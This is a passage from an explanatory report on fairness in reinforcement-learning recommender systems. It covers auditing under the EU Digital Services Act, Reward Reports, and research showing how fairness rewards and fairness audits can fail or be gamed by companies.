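| 40 | Give regulators the data they need to check compliance, and give researchers data for studying systemic risks |

The risks under Article 34 include discrimination and harm to children's rights and to physical and mental well-being. A platform has to consider how the design of its recommender affects these risks, and take regional and linguistic differences into account. A major change of reward could therefore require a new assessment before launch. But Article 34 doesn't require platforms to compare outcomes between particular groups, and it doesn't specify which measure to use. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) points out that the law leaves open which rights to prioritise and which indicators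 would credibly show an infringement.

Under Article 37, auditors can't have provided the platform with other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept fees that depend on the result. Their opinion on compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to set out what it will do in response, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. Platforms publish their risk assessments and audit reports within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential information.

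Article 40 gives regulators the strongest access. They can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender, which should cover the reward. Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data or apply to a national regulator for approval to obtain other data, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains for applicants in Ireland. The approval route became usable only when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set out the procedure, and the application portal opened in October 2025.

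This second route could supply the data a fairness audit most needs, on exposure and outcomes for real users. However, researchers have to show that the data they request are necessary and proportionate, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that they may not know enough about a platform's data to say exactly what they need. The platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, and a company might well argue that its reward is one.

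### What published audits have examined

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first round of audit reports, from late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It covers rules on control over recommendations and on ads that target minors or use sensitive data. The auditors, from the accounting firms EY and KPMG, followed a standard rooted in financial auditing. They mostly inspected documents and settings, interviewed staff and checked that controls existed.

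- On whether platforms know which users are minors, Meta's auditors accepted the age that users state. YouTube's auditors wrote that its classification had reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures.
- On control over recommendations, YouTube's auditors compared results before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence. They didn't say how much.
- TikTok's auditors said they lacked the evidence to tell whether its settings had worked throughout the period.

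TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors reached positive ones despite similar difficulties. That gives platforms a reason to prefer less candid auditors. None of the procedures that Solarova and colleagues describe measured how recommendations affected any group of users. The public audit reports omit confidential annexes, though, and later audits may have gone further. For instance, X (2025) has published an 86-page report covering August 2024 to June 2025, with an appendix on the test procedures and their results.

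Relying on a platform's own explanations is risky. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. They recommend adding tests with simulated users, which EU rules already allow. The Commission's rules on audits, available on EUR-Lex, count test results as evidence alongside documents and interviews.

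The platforms' own risk assessments have similar gaps. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) compares the assessments that Meta and TikTok published between 2023 and 2025. Meta treats well-being as part of every risk rather than as a separate risk, and its reports contain no dedicated analysis of how engagement-driven design affects well-being. Yet Meta's researchers surveyed teenagers about body image during the same period. TikTok added a category for age-appropriate content and online well-being in 2024, after the Commission opened the investigation that later led to its preliminary findings on addictive design.

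### Reward Reports

An auditor can trace harm to a reward only if someone has recorded what the reward was and when it changed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, called a Reward Report. The team keeps updating it after launch as the system learns, whereas existing documents such as "model cards" describe a model at one point in time.

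It has six sections: basic details of the system, what the system optimises and why, the people and institutions it affects, its technical implementation, its evaluation, and plans for maintaining it. The table fills in the four entries that matter most for a fairness audit, using invented details for the opening example.

| Entry | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight metrics | Measures kept out of the reward, and why | Surveyed satisfaction by age group and language |
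| Known failure modes | Earlier cases of reward hacking in the field, and how this system avoids them | Long videos gain too much from watch time, so the reward compares videos of similar length |
| Update triggers | Events that require a review | Satisfaction in any named group falls by more than 5 points |
| Changelog | Each revision, the reason for it and what the team learned | Average up 0.8 points, but the small group down 10; new term removed |

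The trigger in the table also shows why the auditor has to be involved early. With 200 answers per arm, random error alone would produce a measured fall of more than 5 points in about 15% of tests, so the team would need a larger survey before it could use that limit.

The section on people and institutions prompts designers to consider effects on more than users. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of a news recommender trained on clicks, which may lead editors to write more sensational headlines. Testing the policy on a fixed set of articles would miss this change in headlines.

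Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample Reward Reports for several systems, including the film recommender MovieLens and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The samples show what a report can contain, but not whether writing one prevents harm. A company can also leave out embarrassing entries, and the Digital Services Act doesn't require a Reward Report. But regulators could ask for most of its contents under Article 40, and a company that had kept a changelog could answer without reconstructing years of decisions.

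## When fairness rewards and fairness audits fail

A fairness term in the reward is also a proxy. If designers add one because an audit found that a policy treats some suppliers or users badly, the policy can improve its score on the term without helping the people the term is meant to protect. An audit that uses the same measure will miss this failure.

### Adding exposure to the reward

Research on long-term fairness in recommenders mostly concerns items and their suppliers, according to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024). Popular items get most of the displays, which leaves new and niche items little chance to find an audience.

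In *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a film recommender to maximise positive responses while keeping popular films below a set share of its recommendations. They classed the 20% of films displayed most often as popular. One network predicted future responses and another predicted how often popular films would be recommended, so the policy could account for both.

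The table shows their results for lists of ten, on a data set of 1,682 films. Recall is the share of a user's later choices that appeared in the list. The Gini index measures how unequally displays are distributed among the films, and is close to 100% when a single film gets them all.

| Limit on popular films | Their actual share | Recall | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.4% | 8.6% | 98.1% |
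| 80% | 68.3% | 5.8% | 96.9% |
| 40% | 36.7% | 1.7% | 74.1% |

The first limit has no effect, since popular films can't exceed 100% of recommendations. The 80% limit cut recall by a third and popular films' share by 22 percentage points, but the Gini index barely changed. The index would be 96.9% if about 50 films shared all the displays equally, so most niche films must still have had almost none. Ge and colleagues describe this risk. If films C and D both count as niche and D gets more clicks, a policy can satisfy the limit by always choosing D.

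The 40% limit spread displays more evenly, but recall fell by 81%. Some of that loss may not be real, because recall measures agreement with past choices, which favoured popular films. On a larger data set, popular films still made up 63% of recommendations under the 40% limit, so training with a constraint doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet it. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that reinforcement learning methods for fairness are unstable and hard to evaluate on recorded data.

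Other systems give less popular items a bonus instead of setting a limit. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiple of −log(popularity) to the reward, where popularity is the share of users who responded well to the item. An item that 1% of users liked gets twice the bonus of one that 10% liked. A promising new item and an old one that people no longer want get the same bonus if they are equally popular. *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* (2025) criticises existing methods for ignoring this difference, and adjusts an item's exposure according to whether it is growing, mature or in decline.

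Xia and colleagues also reward the policy for changing the user. Their system picks a target based on niche items, then gives the policy a bonus whenever the user's estimated preferences move closer to it. They want to avoid putting people off with sudden unfamiliar recommendations, and many users may welcome a gradual introduction to less-known music. But the bonus directly rewards shifting preferences, which penalties for user tampering are meant to prevent. *Recommendation Fairness* (2021) had already raised the open question of how to keep a changing recommender fair while avoiding user tampering.

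In simulated sessions of up to 30 items, the method earned a total reward of 30.0, compared with 17.4 for the best alternative. Its Gini index was 98.2%, while every alternative's was at least 99.0%. However, the simulated users left whenever they saw three popular items in a row. Any policy that avoided popular items could therefore get longer sessions and more reward, so the result doesn't show that fairness would keep real users watching.

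*Fairness Begins with State* (2026) argues that designers should first improve the system's estimate of what each user likes, and not rely on reward shaping alone. If the system underestimates people's interest in niche items, a fairness bonus would only counteract the error, while a more accurate estimate would reduce it and could help both users and suppliers.

### Meeting an exposure target where nobody looks

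Ge and colleagues count items without considering their position. Their experiments recommended one item at a time, but position matters in a list. Suppose the chance that a user looks at an item is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. A policy that limits popular items to 40% of a list of ten can put four of them at the top, where they get 71% of the attention. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) gives a milder example, in which a protected group gets 25% less exposure once position is taken into account.

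Weighting displays by position closes this loophole but leaves others. Suppose that new suppliers must get 30% of 1,000 displays. In 700 of the displays, the user is watching and clicks on 40% of established suppliers' items and 30% of new suppliers' items. In the other 300, the user has fallen asleep with the app still playing, and any item gets a click 2% of the time.

| Policy | Total clicks | Clicks for new suppliers |
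|---|---|---|
| No target | 286 | 0 |
| New suppliers get 30% of both kinds of display | 265 | 65 |
| New suppliers get only the unwatched displays | 286 | 6 |

The last policy meets the target without losing any clicks, so a reward based on clicks and exposure favours it. (The numbers are invented.) *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) describes the same weakness in search engines, which can give items the correct total exposure but for the wrong queries.

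The designer could instead reward what suppliers gain from being shown. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) calls this gain "impact" and estimates it as exposure multiplied by relevance. Limiting differences in impact would rule out the unwatched displays, but if the designer measures impact in clicks, suppliers can still gain from clickbait.

*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) shows that a supplier can do worse under fair exposure than under random ranking. In its example, two users each see one of two items. Item 1's relevance is 0.8 to the first user and 0.5 to the second, while item 2's is 0.3 and 0.4. The totals are 1.3 and 0.7, so exposure proportional to merit gives item 2 an average of 0.7 displays, all to the second user. Its impact is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, whereas random ranking would give it 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35.

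They propose maximising the product of all the items' impacts. The product is zero if any item gets no impact, so maximising it ensures that every item gets some. In the example, each item gets one display, and the impacts are 0.8 and 0.4. Total benefit to users is 1.20, compared with 1.23 under proportional exposure and 1.30 with no fairness rule.

Saito and Joachims also simulated 100 users and 50 items. When popularity was most uneven, proportional exposure left 40% of the items at least 10% worse off than under random ranking. Maximising the product left none that much worse off, but reduced the benefit to users. A compromise that gave more weight to relevant items brought user benefit to within about 4% of its level under proportional exposure. The method still depends on predicted relevance. It tolerated random prediction errors in the simulations, but a policy trained on those predictions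 could learn to exploit systematic errors.

The effect of a fairness rule also depends on whether the designer applies it to each list or to total exposure. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) proves that enforcing fair exposure in every list can sharply reduce users' benefit without changing any item's total exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (2023) describes a case where every round looks fair but total exposure grows unequal because the algorithm ignores earlier rounds. Both problems are reasons to measure exposure over many users and weeks.

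### Fair decisions can widen gaps later

Fairness audits can fail even when they measure current decisions correctly. The best evidence comes from lending, where a credit score records how one decision affects the next.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose loans change borrowers' scores. In the main simulation, repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it maximises profit by lending only when that chance is at least 80%, so its loans don't lower a group's average score. Requiring equal lending rates in two groups can lower a group's average score, because the bank may have to lend to people who will probably default.

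In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 30 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 40 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the safest first.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 30% (most profitable) | +15.8 |
| 60% | +18.0 |
| 80% | +6.0 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 100% | −6.0 |

A modest increase in lending helps the group, but a large increase harms it. The risk is greatest for small groups, since the bank would rather make some bad loans to a small group than refuse many profitable customers in a large group.

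Liu and colleagues applied the model to about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, requiring equal lending rates across racial groups lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent more cautiously and the requirement did not lower their expected average score. An auditor who checked only the lending rates would have passed the bank in both cases. These results are projections over a single round of lending, not observations of actual loans or score changes.

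People's reactions can also change the effect of a fairness rule. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a 2020 paper that compares a "leg-up" effect, in which being selected helps people improve, with a "lack of motivation" effect. A fairness rule reduces inequality if the leg-up effect is stronger, but can reinforce it if the lack of motivation effect is stronger.

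D'Amour and colleagues studied effects over many rounds using simple simulators described in Google's *ML-fairness-gym*. Later work has reused their lending simulator. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) reports that policies can satisfy a fairness rule at every step and still widen the gap in credit scores. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that even adding standard fairness constraints to a long-term objective doesn't necessarily produce long-term fairness.

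A recommender could cause similar harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see an ad for something that doesn't interest them may become even less interested. If that is true of computing courses, advertising them equally often to two groups could widen the gap in interest between them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains how a policy that maximises immediate engagement can also harm a disadvantaged group by driving it away, whereas one that plans for fairness may give that group extra exposure now to keep it engaged later.

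### Equal scores can hide unequal benefit

An audit can find two groups equal because its signal is less accurate for one of them. Suppose an auditor counts a session as good if the user watched to the end. In both groups, 90% of users who benefited watched to the end. Among those who didn't benefit, 10% watched to the end in group 1 and 50% in group 2, whose members find it harder to stop.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
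|---|---|---|
| People who benefited | 60% | 20% |
| Sessions counted as good | 58% | 58% |

The audit finds perfect equality, although group 1 benefits three times as often. A fairness term based on the same signal would preserve the difference. More data wouldn't help either, because the error is systematic.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines a related error that arises when a system has outcomes only for the people it selects. Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the bank lends to 80 of them in one group and 40 in the other. The true approval rates among good borrowers are 80% and 40%. But the bank can identify good borrowers only among the people it approved, so both rates appear to be 100%. In simulated lending, a method that corrected for the missing outcomes was as fair as one given the true outcomes. When the correction was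 too weak, the gap between measured and true inequality grew early in training. Recommenders also lack outcomes for items they never showed.

Data on suppliers can be wrong too. Suppose an item gets 20 clicks from 200 views, but the system estimates only 100 views. Its click rate then appears to be 20% instead of 10%, and a merit-based rule gives it too much exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) therefore proposes avoiding rankings whose exposure the system can't estimate reliably.

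Measurement error can strengthen the case for a fairness rule. Liu and colleagues show that if a bank systematically underestimates a disadvantaged group's scores, it lends to too few people in that group. A rule that raises the group's lending rate is then more likely to help. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the measured signal is too high or too low.

### Groups can look equal while subgroups are harmed

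Suppose an audit compares users by age and, separately, by language. The table shows the share of satisfied users in four subgroups of equal size.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Older users | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| All ages | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both comparisons find no difference, yet half of all users are in a subgroup where only 40% are satisfied.

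Testing every combination of characteristics soon requires a large number of survey answers. Five characteristics with two values each produce 32 combinations. Detecting a 10-point fall in one subgroup takes about 380 answers, so the full audit needs about 12,000 under each reward. It would still miss a subgroup defined by something nobody recorded, such as a recent bereavement.

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence, again from simulated lending. They trained a lender to approve good male and female borrowers at equal rates. The lender met this target early, and from then on the fairness term no longer affected its choices and it maximised only profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. An audit of approval rates does not count people who have given up, because they no longer appear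 in the data.

### Adjusting a system to pass

An auditor can inspect only some of a system's decisions, and a dishonest company can keep those decisions fair while changing the rest. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room this leaves. Let N be the number of decisions the company would reverse to make the outcome as unequal as possible, B the number the auditor checks, and s the size of the larger group. The gap in approval rates can then grow by at least

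(N − B)/s

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, with approval rates of 60% and 50%. The company could widen the gap by approving the 400 people it rejected in the first group and rejecting the 500 it approved in the second, so N = 900. If the auditor checks 200 people, the gap can still grow from the certified 10 points to 80. If the auditor checks 800, the gap can still double to 20 points.

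The formula assumes that the company can change any unchecked decision individually, which is the worst case for the auditor. It also assumes that the auditor checks exactly the decisions the company most wants to change, which favours the auditor. In experiments with ordinary classifiers, the company had less freedom than the formula allows, but larger audits still reduced manipulation without eliminating it. A recommender makes so many decisions that any audit covers a tiny fraction of them.

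A company can also give false answers during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) models a platform that changes as few answers as possible to appear fair. An auditor who already has a good idea of the correct answers can detect some of these changes. Verma and colleagues note that such knowledge helps only under certain conditions, and that a platform can work around the knowledge if it is public.

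*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) treats honesty separately from fairness. The auditor has to check whether the interface provided for the audit gives the same answers as the live system. For a recommender, the auditor could compare the official interface's results with what data donors and undeclared test accounts see.

### Learning after the audit

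A system can also become unfair after an audit without anyone intending it. In the earlier two-item example, the policy that retrains on its own output gradually moves most displays from B to A, even though the reward and the learning method stay the same. An audit of B's exposure after the first round would soon be out of date.

Ge and colleagues compared two ways of dealing with such changes over 400 recommendations. The first re-ranked items to meet a fairness rule but updated its list of popular films only once every 100 recommendations. The second, their own policy, kept learning and responded to changes in popularity throughout. Their policy distributed displays much more evenly and was more accurate. However, its fairness fluctuated more, so a single audit could have measured it when it was unusually high or low.

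### Equally bad for everyone

An audit that only measures differences between groups also can't detect reward hacking that affects every group equally. Suppose men and women respond to items A and B in exactly the same way. A policy rewarded for clicks still shows A, which helps far fewer people than B, but the gap between the groups is zero whichever item it shows.

A fairness term can even cause this kind of failure. An auditor who looks only at the gap would prefer 60% satisfaction in two equally large groups to 70% in one and 62% in the other, although both groups would be worse off. Training would favour the same policy if the reward were average satisfaction minus the gap, because the equal policy would score 60 and the unequal one 66 − 8 = 58. Rewarding the outcome of the worst-off group would avoid this.

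Simulated lending provides some evidence of this. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, one policy had to keep the approval rates of good borrowers nearly equal across groups. It did, but it approved fewer good borrowers than the paper's own method and left a wider gap in credit scores. In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022), one constrained policy was among the fairest but failed to make a profit. Profit in that simulation roughly followed the number of loans, so the policy may have looked fair partly because it lent so little.

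### Which remedies researchers have tested

The most promising results come from targeting outcomes instead of decisions. Liu and colleagues proposed maximising a disadvantaged group's improvement while limiting the bank's loss of profit. Palit and colleagues tested a related idea, penalising the difference in wealth between men and women. The penalty closed the wealth gap, gave nearly everyone a loan and kept two thirds of the maximum profit. But borrowers in their simulation never lost wealth when they defaulted, so the harm from excessive lending that Liu and colleagues identified couldn't occur. This makes generous lending look safer than it is.

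Palit and colleagues also tried rewarding the outcome of the worse-off group. Penalising the gap produced more equal wealth, as expected, since the penalty targets equality directly. The comparison doesn't show which objective is better for the worse-off group, and because it involved two named groups, it provides little evidence about hidden subgroups. Saito and Joachims' product rule doesn't require named groups, but they tested it for suppliers, not users.

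*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) constrains training with measurements of later effects. The auditor then needs an outcome that training doesn't use. For a news app, the designer might constrain the regret readers report after a week, and the auditor might test what they know after three months. The lending simulations don't test this safeguard, because their designers can observe the true outcome.

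Repeated audits should catch drift, but their timing matters. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) suggests recalibrating fairness constraints periodically but does not test how often to do so. Ge and colleagues' experiment supports adjusting a policy frequently, which is different from having outsiders audit it frequently. Auditing after each major retraining, and at unannounced times in between, would make it harder for a company to prepare a special version for the auditors.

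The argument for showing auditors the reward itself is based more on reasoning than on experiments. In the example with items A and B, an auditor who saw that the reward counted only clicks would know to compare clicks with benefit, even if every group looked equal. An auditor could also spot a fairness term that ignores position or rewards the policy for changing users' preferences. But an auditor can't tell from the reward alone what the policy has learned, and a company could disclose one reward while training on another. The auditor would also need to see the training records and be able to have the company retrain the policy without a suspect term.
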